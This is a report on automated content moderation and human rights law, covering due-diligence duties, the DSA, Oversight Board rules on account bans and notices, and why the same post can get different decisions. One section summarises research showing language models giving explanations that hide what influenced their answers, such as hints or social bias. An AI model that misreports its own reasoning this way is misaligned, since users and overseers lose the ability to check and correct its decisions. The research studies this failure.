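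Under Principle 19, the company should make staff at the right level responsible for acting on what it learns from consultation, and give them the budget and decision-making process to do so. Here, someone must have the authority to delay the launch. The platform might release the LLM only in the languages where it did better, keep people reviewing posts in the smaller language, or use a warning screen where the model's verdict is doubtful. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends gradual deployment, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and human oversight.

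After the launch, Principle 20 calls for the platform to track the system's effects using both numbers and the accounts of affected people. Useful numbers would include wrongful removals by language and type of post, missed violations, the share of appeals that succeed, and how often the model gives a different verdict on the same post. The appeal success rate alone is a poor guide because many people never appeal. The platform should also have qualified people judge random samples of removed posts. It should repeat the assessment before major changes, such as a new model version or a rewritten policy, and when social tensions rise in a country.

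Under Principle 21, companies whose operations pose a risk of severe harm should report formally, with enough information for outsiders to judge whether their response was adequate. By that standard, if the platform announced 12% fewer mistakes, it would also need to publish the error rates before and after, including those for the smaller language, and describe how it measured them. Meta's announcement of over 60% fewer mistakes would not be enough on its own. Companies may withhold some details for legitimate commercial confidentiality, but an error rate for each language reveals little about how a model works.

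When something still goes wrong, Principle 22 says the company should provide for a remedy or cooperate in one. Restoring one user's post may not be enough. If her case exposed a fault in how the model handles quoted slurs, the platform should look for other people it wronged in the same way, including those who did not complain.

### Dividing responsibility between platform and supplier

The platform causes the wrongful removal because it chose the model, wrote the policy, and decided that a verdict would lead to a removal and a strike. It cannot answer a complaint by blaming the supplier. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found companies trying to avoid responsibility in a similar way, and gives the example of Spain's football league, which was fined over an alleged failure to assess data protection risks before it installed biometric identification in stadiums. The league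 responded that it was not responsible for processing the data.

The supplier's responsibility depends on what it did. If it knew that the model performed badly in the smaller language and sold it as reliable there, it probably contributed to the harm and should share in the remedy. If the platform left the exception for condemnation out of the written policy, the model may have just applied the text it received. The supplier would then be closer to being directly linked to the harm than to contributing to it. It should still use what influence it has, for instance by warning customers that the model needs explicit exceptions. The Principles give no percentage split, and the two companies could dispute the facts for a long time. The user shouldn't have to wait for the result. She can complain to the platform, which can pursue the supplier under their contract.

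A platform's responsibility also extends to its suppliers. The UN human rights office's 2025 report on technology companies draws attention to the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*. If an AI supplier's contractor mistreats these workers, the platform is linked to the harm through its purchase. A single platform may have little influence over a large AI developer, and the Working Group suggests that buyers act together to gain more.

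Many platforms will not have a separate supplier. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, by the sustainable business consultancy BSR, divides the industry into suppliers, developers of foundation models, downstream developers, deployers and individual users. One company can hold several of these roles, as BSR notes of OpenAI. A platform that trains and runs its own automated moderator has the responsibilities of both a developer and a deployer.

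### How the Principles reached platforms

The UN had earlier commissioned a proposal to make corporations comply with human rights obligations, but never adopted it. Ruggie then spent six years in discussions that led to the Principles, which ask companies only to "respect" rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously. Social media companies took little notice at first. Di Stefano (2025) recounts in *International human rights law in content moderation* that they presented themselves as neutral services that helped people speak, and that regulators mostly worried about censorship by governments. That changed after 2016, with the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and reports on Facebook's role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

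In April 2018, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, made the first comprehensive case for basing platform rules on human rights law. In his report to the Human Rights Council, he proposed that companies write its principles directly into their terms of service and justify their restrictions by the tests of legality, necessity and legitimacy that apply to states. He called this "human rights by default". The legal scholar evelyn douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, credits Kaye with leading a movement that academics, civil society groups and then the platforms themselves joined. (She writes her name in lower case.)

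Facebook said it would consider international human rights standards, including Article 19, when it weighed the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. In March 2021 it adopted a corporate human rights policy. Both commitments leave Facebook considerable discretion. Susan Benesch observes in *But Facebook's Not a Country* that weighing human rights among other factors is very different from putting them at the centre of a decision.

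OHCHR launched the B-Tech project to give states and technology companies practical guidance on applying the Principles. B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) calls on companies to examine and change their own business practices, and to influence partners and peers to act responsibly. B-Tech later published three papers on generative AI and a list of its human rights risks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*. B-Tech also runs a group in which companies learn from one another, though membership is weak evidence of how a company moderates content.

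The Working Group's June 2026 reports to the Human Rights Council covered subjects other than AI, including agribusiness and the consent of Indigenous peoples (UN Human Rights Council, 2026, session programme). The UN human rights office addressed AI in its report of 18 June 2026, which makes due diligence the central concept but deals mainly with what states must do (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*). The office also holds that states must regulate private developers and deployers of AI (CADE, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*). The most direct call on platforms came in a Human Rights Council resolution, which urged social media companies and AI developers to carry out due diligence and to be more open about content moderation and automated decisions (Media Rights Agenda, *Landmark UN Human Rights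 Council Resolution*).

### Does human rights law constrain platforms or flatter them?

The critique in douek's article is sympathetic. She wants limits on platforms' power, accepts that their decisions raise human rights problems, and counts a common vocabulary and attention to process among the benefits of human rights law. But she asks why companies devoted to growth agreed so readily to rules meant to restrain them. One possible answer is that they expect the rules to have very little effect on what they do.

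Her first reason is that the Principles are not binding, and outsiders rarely have enough information to tell whether a company complies. If adopting the language of human rights has no downside, she argues, a company would be almost irrational not to adopt it. The company then gains legitimacy without giving its users any new protection, which scholars call "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag.

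Benesch replies that law and public pressure have made other industries pollute less and build safer cars, and could improve platforms' conduct too. A public standard also gives users and critics something specific to hold a company to. Di Stefano goes further and considers many of the criticisms overblown. She thinks they rest on a traditional view of international law as binding rules between states. She instead sees the use of human rights norms by Meta and the Oversight Board as a sign that international law is changing.

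She may be right about where the law is heading, but that is little help to someone who has lost an account today. Norms can influence a company before they bind it, and the Oversight Board has used them to rule against Meta. Such norms work best when an outside body can see the evidence and has some power to act. When the company controls both the evidence and the outcome, douek's suspicion is reasonable.

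A different objection is that the law was written for states. The ICCPR lets a state restrict speech only for certain aims, and profit is not one of them. Evelyn Mary Aswad, now a co-chair of the Oversight Board, has asked whether a test that requires a public aim can realistically apply to companies that exist to make money. Benesch answers that public aims and profit often coincide, because users and advertisers also want less abuse. More broadly, she proposes interpreting the law for companies, keeping the aims that suit them, such as protecting public health.

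Spam is a hard case for this answer. Almost everyone wants platforms to remove it, yet Benesch concedes that doing so ostensibly serves none of the aims listed in Article 19. One could stretch "the rights of others" to cover spam, but she warns that a broad reading of that phrase could justify almost any removal. It seems more honest to accept that a private service may have some rules a state could not, and to apply the strict test to rules that restrict public debate. The Principles do not define the boundary between these two kinds of rules.

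The objection that troubles moderators most is that human rights law often does not yield one answer. According to douek, it gives platforms little practical guidance in many, if not most, difficult cases, such as those involving hate speech and election interference. Benesch's own account provides an example. Article 20 of the ICCPR requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement, while the UN convention against racial discrimination requires them to punish all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority. A post that asserts such an idea without inciting anyone could fall under the convention but not Article 20.

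Benesch replies that, apart from two prohibitions, the ICCPR does not dictate which speech to restrict. It sets out a process for making and justifying restrictions, and platforms that follow it may arrive at different rules, just as countries pass different laws. Di Stefano adds that national constitutions are indeterminate too, since they protect "free speech" in a few words and leave courts to argue over the rest.

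These replies are stronger on procedure than on substance. Human rights law may not settle whether a platform should ban a racist theory, and a company can cite it for either result. The law is much clearer that the company should publish the rule, test its moderator in each language, and consider a warning screen before removing content. In the bus case, it also gives a fairly clear answer on substance. So the objection is strongest against a company that assumes citing Article 19 is enough to justify its decision.

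Barrie Sander's 2020 article on human rights and moderation, which has "promise and pitfalls" in its subtitle, doesn't fit on one side of this debate. In her notes, douek lists him both among those who echoed Kaye's call and among those who offered constructive criticism, while Di Stefano cites him alongside the critics. His position is perhaps the most practical of the three, since a platform can use the framework but must still show evidence that the framework changed a decision.

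### Where due diligence is binding

Some of what the Principles recommend is now law, at least in Europe. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment includes their moderation systems, so replacing a classifier with an LLM across a whole service could trigger a legal duty to assess the change first. The platforms must also reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit each year, and the European Commission can fine them.

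The EU's general law on the subject, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, will cover fewer companies than its drafters planned. Changes agreed in December 2025 limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Companies will not have to comply until July 2029. The largest platforms are big enough to be covered, but the directive mainly addresses harm in companies' operations and supply chains, so it seems better suited to protecting workers who label data for a supplier than users whose posts are removed.

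The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that join it, but lets them decide how far its measures apply to private companies acting on their own behalf. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights criticises this gap.

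Outside Europe, users depend more on national courts. In November 2025 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pointed to recent findings in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that companies can be held accountable for human rights abuses (Global Issues, *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*, 2025). A claim over a wrongly removed post is different, because those cases concerned companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices. Türk also backed a binding treaty on business and human rights, which states are still negotiating.

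## What must a platform tell the person it acts against?

Users cannot follow rules they cannot find, and they need to know the basis for a decision to respond to it. Under Article 19 of the ICCPR, states must therefore set clear rules in advance and give reasons afterwards. The Oversight Board has tried to work out in detail what both duties mean for a company that closes accounts.

### The first account case

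The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, issued in June 2026, concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta permanently disabled in 2025. It was the Board's first case about permanently disabling an account.

Meta referred five of the account's posts. Two showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third called her a "whore" and claimed, without evidence, that she had engaged in sexual activity with a public figure. A fourth used an anti-gay slur against prominent politicians. The fifth showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, alleged that they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

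Meta removed the last two posts soon after they appeared, but it did not review either bullseye post until the journalist complained to employees she knew. They escalated her complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the sexual insult and applied a strike. It identified the threats and closed the account only after the second. The Board said that anyone without her connections would have had no recourse.

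Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. The account was close to the number of strikes at which Meta closes accounts automatically.

The Board upheld the ban because it considered the bullseye images credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouragement for others to do so. It found no sign that they were figurative and no public interest in keeping them up. One contained only the threat, and the other also compared politicians to autocrats, which had no connection to the threat. The account holder's record also counted, though it did not decide the case. He had continued despite repeated warnings, and the Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

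The Board heard from the journalist but not from the account holder, because Meta had brought the case and he had filed no appeal. That is an awkward gap in a decision so concerned with due process, even if he could have said little in his defense given the images. The Board said Meta's slowness had also harmed him, since quicker action might have given him more chances to understand what he was doing wrong and stop.

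More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, most of them from users who did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing similar. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, that they had never received an explanation, or that the appeal system did not work. Some had opened new accounts just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support agents, and still got no meaningful help. People who respond to a public call are not a representative sample, so we can't use the comments to estimate how often Meta bans someone by mistake.

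The Board based its legal analysis on the Guiding Principles and the three tests in Article 19(3) of the ICCPR. It used the term "due process" throughout but did not cite Article 14. The decision therefore supports the view that a company can owe notice and reasons even if it does not resemble a court.

### Rules a user can find in advance

Meta disables an account for a single violation if it is grave, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat to someone's life. Less serious violations result in strikes, which expire after a year. Penalties increase as strikes accumulate, and Meta disables the account at a set number, with a separate threshold for severe strikes.

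A user has to read two policies and three other pages on Meta's website to piece this together, and the pages contradict each other. According to one, a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes; according to another, after ten. The contradiction concerns this temporary restriction, not the ban, but a user with six strikes still can't tell what should happen to her.

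Instagram users have even less information about penalties, because the restrictions Meta lists apply only to Facebook. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules and only stops them from broadcasting live, which requires more than 1,000 followers. A user with fewer followers could therefore fail to notice the last penalty before a permanent ban.

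The Board also criticised the track that handles grave violations. Meta's reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board found broad enough for two reviewers to reach different outcomes without good reason. It asked for a more detailed framework that still leaves room for context.

The Board's guiding principles on rules are for the industry, not only Meta. Under them, a company should explain how it punishes posts and other behaviour, which violations lead to gradual penalties or to an immediate ban, and any differences in penalties between its platforms or between public and private spaces. It should also publish the threshold for each penalty, including the ban, and the factors its staff consider. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta.

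A harasser could use a published threshold to work out how many violations he can commit before reaching it. This risk is smaller if the platform can still ban him immediately for a grave violation. Keeping thresholds secret also means that people who want to follow the rules get no warning when they are close to one.

EU law already requires some of this. Article 14 of the DSA, which is unrelated to Article 14 of the ICCPR, requires online services to describe their moderation policies, procedures and tools in their terms. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union explicitly covers algorithmic decision-making and human review, and services must tell users about significant changes. But the article requires "information on" these policies, which may not mean their full text. A platform could argue that it need not publish the exact instructions it gives an LLM moderator. If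 those instructions were stricter than the public rule, the model would apply a rule that users could not read.

### Reasons after a decision

Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons when a platform removes or demotes content, cuts off payments, or suspends or closes an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The user must receive the statement by the time the restriction starts. It must contain at least:

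- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which territory and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's notice or on its own initiative;
- whether it used automated means to take the decision or to find the content;
- for allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and why the content is illegal under it;
- for a breach of the platform's terms, the contractual ground and why the content breaches it;
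- how the user can seek redress, whether through the platform, an out-of-court body or a court.

The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must let the user use those routes to redress effectively. There are exceptions for deceptive high-volume commercial content, for users whose contact details the platform doesn't have, and for official orders, which the DSA covers separately. The list does not include a classifier's score, threshold or error rate. A platform can probably meet the automation requirement by telling the user that software made the decision.

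Under the Board's principles on reasons, users should also have a dashboard that shows the status of their account, past violations and any pending appeal, in a form they can download. They should receive notices promptly, in a language they understand, and learn what part automation or a government request played in the decision. Someone who has lost her account should still be able to see the reasons and reach the appeal system, so a notice inside the app is not enough if she can't log in.

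Civil society groups had been asking for much of this for years. Under the original version of the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary moderation standard first published in 2018, companies should publish the number of posts and accounts they act against, tell all users what they prohibit, tell each affected user why they acted, and offer an appeal (Benton Institute, *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*). A second edition, published in December 2021, covers a wider range of content and actions and adds principles on cultural competence and state involvement. By then, twelve major companies, including Apple, Meta and Google, had endorsed the Principles, according to the Santa Clara Principles Coalition (2021). The Principles can apply anywhere, but a company that endorses them and then sends vague notices faces no fine under them, though it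 might under the DSA.

For the hypothetical post about the bus, a poor notice could look like this:

> Your post goes against our Community Standards on hate speech, so we removed it. If you think we made a mistake, you can request a review.

The user learns which policy the platform had in mind and almost nothing else. She doesn't know which words caused the problem, that the policy has an exception, or that she now has a strike. A better notice would read:

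> On 4 May we removed your post about the bus worldwide and put one strike on your account. The strike expires in a year. It is your first, so you can post as usual. Our rule on hateful conduct bans slurs used as insults but allows you to quote a slur to condemn it. Our software detected a slur in your second sentence and removed the post. It did not check separately whether the exception applied. Nobody reported the post, no government asked us to act, and no person has reviewed it. If you were quoting the word to condemn it, you can tell us here within six months. You can also go to an independent dispute body or a court.

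The better notice embarrasses the platform by showing that it applied only half of the rule. If a company had to write such a notice before each removal, it might send posts like this one to a human reviewer first. A detailed notice can also teach abusive users which words to misspell to avoid detection. That may justify a shorter notice in some cases, but it doesn't justify leaving out an exception that the platform has already published.

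### What platforms report to the EU

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study by Kaushal and colleagues, called this approach revolutionary compared with periodic reports and audits, because it covers individual decisions almost as they happen.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) gives a total of more than 4.7 billion statements listed in the database on 16 November 2026. An undated European Commission overview counts about 3.8 billion in 180 days, or some 21 million a day, from 367 active platforms. Platforms labelled 43% of those decisions fully automated. These figures cover online shops as well as social media, and unsafe products and consumer information rank second and third among the reported violations.

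*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), the newest audit of social media, compares 630 million statements that the eight largest platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the companies' own transparency reports. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation. X described nearly all of its decisions as manual, yet it acted on the content the same day it appeared, and almost all of that content was synthetic media. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible.

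The number of decisions often doesn't match either. The table shows, in millions, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
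| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

If a decision has no entry, nobody outside the company can use the database to examine it. The user may still have received notice, because the platform sends that separately. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even a complete entry leaves out the moderated content, so a reader can't judge whether the decision was right. The entry also leaves out the options for redress, on the ground that only the affected user needs them.

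The reasons platforms give have been slow to improve. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) compared the database's first 100 days with a similar period in 2024. The platforms' average use of one generic category, "scope of platform service", fell only slightly, from 42.68% to 41.04%. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields that could have added context.

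Brandes examined the free text in 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 didn't explain why the item broke the rule. Under a stricter reading, 24 didn't. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The one statement that passed the stricter reading was about a browser extension that requested two named permissions it didn't use. That takes one sentence to explain, so an adequate explanation can be short. However, the sample is very small, and a language model coded it, though Brandes checked the results. He also saw only the public entries, which may be less detailed than the notices users received.

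Some of the vagueness may come from the form. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the form's categories overlap. The catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which also fall under more specific headings. Every banned post breaches the platform's terms, so the catch-all is always accurate and easy to choose. They also used a language model to match the categories to the terms of 31 services, but it agreed poorly with their human annotator, so their reading of the form is the better evidence. They recommend different forms for different types of service, with more compulsory fields, though more fields will not help if platforms fill them with "VIDE".

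### Do explanations change what people do?

The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate most communities and choose whether to explain a removal. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, and communities that explain removals may differ in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused all of the improvement.

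In a companion survey the same year, Jhaver and other colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users shortly after their posts were removed, and 37% did not understand why. Those who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair. J. Nathan Matias tested advance notice in a 2019 field experiment that displayed the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions in a large science community on Reddit. Newcomers' compliance rose by about eight percentage points, and more of them took part.

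In 2024 Jhaver, Himanshu Rathi and Koustuv Saha studied 85.5 million posts in two Reddit communities and found that bystanders who saw an explanation of someone else's removal later posted more than similar users who had not. Public explanations could therefore benefit people other than the person who broke the rule, at least in communities with a shared purpose. It is harder to say whether a private notice from Meta would have a similar effect.

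Fewer removals are also an ambiguous measure of success. If the user in the bus example received the poor notice, she might never quote a slur again, and the platform would count her as having learned the rules, even though she had given up something they allow. A false explanation can change behaviour, and a persuasive one might reduce removals as much as a correct one.

### Is an LLM's explanation the reason for its decision?

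A classifier produces only a score, so a platform might ask an LLM to write the notice after the classifier has removed the post. That LLM had no part in the decision, so it can argue for the removal but has no special knowledge of what produced the score. Its notice deserves the same distrust as reasons a government agency supplies after it has acted. As Brandes notes, American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and distrust later reasons as "post hoc rationalization".

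An LLM moderator that both decides and explains is a harder case. If it gives the verdict first, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. If it reasons first, the reasoning can affect the verdict, but so can features of the post that the reasoning never mentions. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what led to the output.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be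 longer than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is honest.

Katie Matton and colleagues studied a problem closer to moderation in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They changed one detail of a question at a time, such as a person's social identity, and compared the details that changed a language model's answer with those the model cited in its explanation. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias. An automated moderator with the same fault could treat a post differently because of the writer's dialect but cite a neutral rule against slurs as the reason.

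An explanation can also be sound and still not describe what happened. In another 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That method justifies the answer, but the model had not used it. The models in these experiments have since been replaced, and none of the experiments involved content moderation, so the percentages should not be applied to Meta's current system. The results still make it unsafe to assume that an explanation is faithful without testing it.

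By contrast, anyone who has the rule and the post can check a justification. Brandes illustrates the difference with two invented decision records. In one, an automated system applied a rule to a case the rule did not cover. The record was truthful, so a reader could apply the rule to the listed facts and find the mistake. In the other, he rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement. That record read well and passed every automated check, and a reader could have discovered the change only by consulting a separate log.

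If an LLM moderator wrote that the bus post "contains a slur and therefore breaks the rule", the user could answer that the rule allows quoting a slur to condemn it. She would win that argument without knowing how the model works. But if the verdict was actually caused by her brother's dialect, which she had quoted along with the slur, nobody could tell from reading the post or the explanation. To find out, the platform would have to rewrite the quotation in standard English, run the post again several times and compare the verdicts.

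People often misreport their own reasoning too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right most often, about 40% of the time. When asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned the pair's position. Judges must give reasons that others can examine, but the law has never required an accurate account of their thinking. A platform can reasonably offer the same kind of reasons. But a hidden bias in one model can affect millions of posts, while a reviewer's bias affects only the posts she sees. The platform can also test the model by rerunning it on altered posts as often as it likes, which it could never do with a reviewer. Until it has done so, it should present the model's explanation to the user as an argument for the decision, not as an account of how the model decided.

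## Why can the same post get different decisions?

Rerunning a model on the same post is a good way to test its explanations, but its decision may also change. The platform could remove the user's post condemning the slur on the bus while leaving up an identical one from someone else, or allow hers on Monday and remove it on Tuesday. Five things can cause this: the random seed in training, variation between runs, the wording of the prompt or policy, updates to the model or policy, and small edits to a post near a threshold.

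Only run-to-run variation is strictly non-determinism, meaning that a system can give different outputs for the same input. In the other four cases, something changed between the two decisions, such as the model or one word of the post, though the change may not affect whether the post breaks the rule.

### Random seeds in training

To build a classifier, engineers often take a general language model, add a final layer filled with random numbers, and train it on labelled posts in a random order. The seed is a number that fixes both the starting values and the order. Two models trained on the same posts with different seeds make about the same number of mistakes, but on different posts. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

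A deployed classifier may score a user's post at 0.83 every time, so she can't tell that a copy trained from another seed would have scored it at 0.76 and left it up.

Gomez and colleagues base their legal argument on this problem, and they measured how common it is. They tested eight popular toxicity classifiers and picked the most accurate as their reference. They trained the same underlying model 40 times on the same 4,601 examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 copies whose training error was close enough to the reference model's to count as equally good. Accuracy on ToxiGen's test examples varied little across these copies, from 83.4% to 86.8%.

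They used two measures of disagreement. Measured arbitrariness is the share of posts on which at least two of the models disagree. For n posts:

Measured arbitrariness = (number of posts with at least one vote on each side) ÷ n

Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that disagree about a post. If k of M models vote to remove it, then:

Pairwise disagreement for one post = 2k(M − k) ÷ (M(M − 1))

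The average pairwise disagreement is the mean of this figure over all n posts. Suppose five models, which make ten pairs, vote on four posts.

| Post | Votes to remove | Votes to keep | Do any models disagree? | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | No | 0 of 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| D | 0 | 5 | No | 0 of 10 |

Two of the four posts are contested, so measured arbitrariness is 50%. The average pairwise disagreement is the mean of 0%, 40%, 60% and 0%, which is 25%. If the platform replaced one of these models with another at random, it should expect a quarter of its decisions to change, even though half of them can depend on which model it uses.

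Gomez and colleagues ran the 35 copies on four datasets of toxic and harmless text. They repeated the experiment with a smaller model trained on comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool.

| | ToxiGen models | Jigsaw models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies trained | 40 | 20 |
| Copies kept | 35 | 16 |
| Measured arbitrariness | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 8.3% | 6.9% |

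The two ToxiGen figures together show how the copies typically split. All the disagreement comes from the 34.2% of posts that are contested, so the average pairwise disagreement on those posts is 8.3 ÷ 34.2, or about 24%. If a share p of the copies is in the minority, two copies chosen at random disagree with a probability of roughly 2p(1 − p), which equals 24% when p is about 14%. A typical contested post therefore has about five copies on one side and thirty on the other, though some posts will split more evenly and others will have only one copy in the minority. The judge's coin flip is therefore a loose comparison, because the copies split far from evenly on most contested posts.

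Measured arbitrariness can only stay the same or rise when a model is added to the comparison, because the new model can make a unanimous post contested but can't make a contested post unanimous. Suppose 3% of all the copies one could train would dissent on a certain post. A sample of 16 copies has about a 39% chance of including at least one dissenter, and a sample of 35 has about a 66% chance. The figures of 34% and 24% therefore don't show that the ToxiGen models are much less stable than the Jigsaw models. Average pairwise disagreement doesn't inherently tend to rise as models are added, and on that measure the two sets of models are much closer, at 8.3% and 6.9%.

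The test posts were also unusually hard. One dataset, DynaHate, was written to fool classifiers, and the reference model got only 58% of its posts right. Calling every post harmless would have scored about 56%. Most posts on a real platform are easier, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often decisions on ordinary posts depend on a seed.

Disagreement also varied with the group that a text targeted. Among the ToxiGen models, measured arbitrariness was 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and around 30% for misogynist or misandrist speech. The gaps were wider among the Jigsaw models, where measured arbitrariness was more than twice as high for racist speech as for misogynist or misandrist speech. The experiment had no information on who wrote the texts, so the results are better evidence of how reliably a classifier protects a group than of how it treats the group's own posts.

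Using two datasets that record individual annotators' labels, Gomez and colleagues found that the copies disagreed with each other more about sentences that had split the annotators, but also disagreed often about sentences the annotators had labelled unanimously. This evidence is a little weaker because one of the datasets includes sentences with only one annotator, where no split was possible. The other dataset consists of Wikipedia comments. Across all the trained copies, the ToxiGen models disagreed on 26.5% of those comments, while the Jigsaw models, which had seen some of them in training, disagreed on only 4.7%. Models may therefore decide much more consistently on familiar material than on new slang or a new event.

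All of these are small models from before 2025. The larger one has about 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), whereas current LLMs can have hundreds of billions. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on a model such as GPT-5.6, because only its developer can retrain it. A platform that uses such a model also depends on someone else's single training run, so any effect of the seed reaches all of its users at once.

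### Variation from one run to the next

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If the model gives "remove" a probability of 55% for the bus post and "keep" 45%, and the software draws according to those probabilities, two runs will disagree about half the time. At 95% and 5%, they will disagree less than 10% of the time.

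Repeated runs on the same post often differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and so should give identical results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the clearest explanation.

Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. An LLM does billions of such sums for each token.

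Thinking Machines found that when an LLM generates text, the order changes between runs mainly because of batching. A server handles many people's requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change how the chip divides up its sums. In a very close case, the verdict on the bus post could therefore depend on how many other people were posting at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel processors, which may finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines found that this hardly matters.

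To test this, the company gave a large Alibaba Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

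The test is fairly reassuring for a moderator that outputs a single word, since the runs did not differ in the first 102 tokens. A model that reasons at length before its verdict has many more places where two runs can diverge. Most such differences are probably harmless, like the one about Feynman's birthplace, but one could lead the model to treat a quoted slur as an insult.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 60,668 comments from news sites, then label them again in a later batch. The label changed on 2.4% of them, or roughly 1,450 comments. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.93 between the two runs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

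The 2.4% rate is a share of all comments, most of which were never likely to be flagged. For people who lose a post, the more relevant rate is the share of flagged comments that would not be flagged in a second run. Haiku flagged about 22% of the full collection. If about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, about 1.2% of all comments were flagged in the first run but not in the second, or about one flagged comment in eighteen.

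Tests that report only averages can miss decisions that change between runs. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that screen prompts to AI chatbots and the chatbots' answers, ran most of the systems five times, at temperature zero where possible. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 74.1% of harmful prompts, and that figure varied by about 0.1 percentage points between runs. But the average would stay the same if ten prompts went from caught to missed and ten others went from missed to caught.

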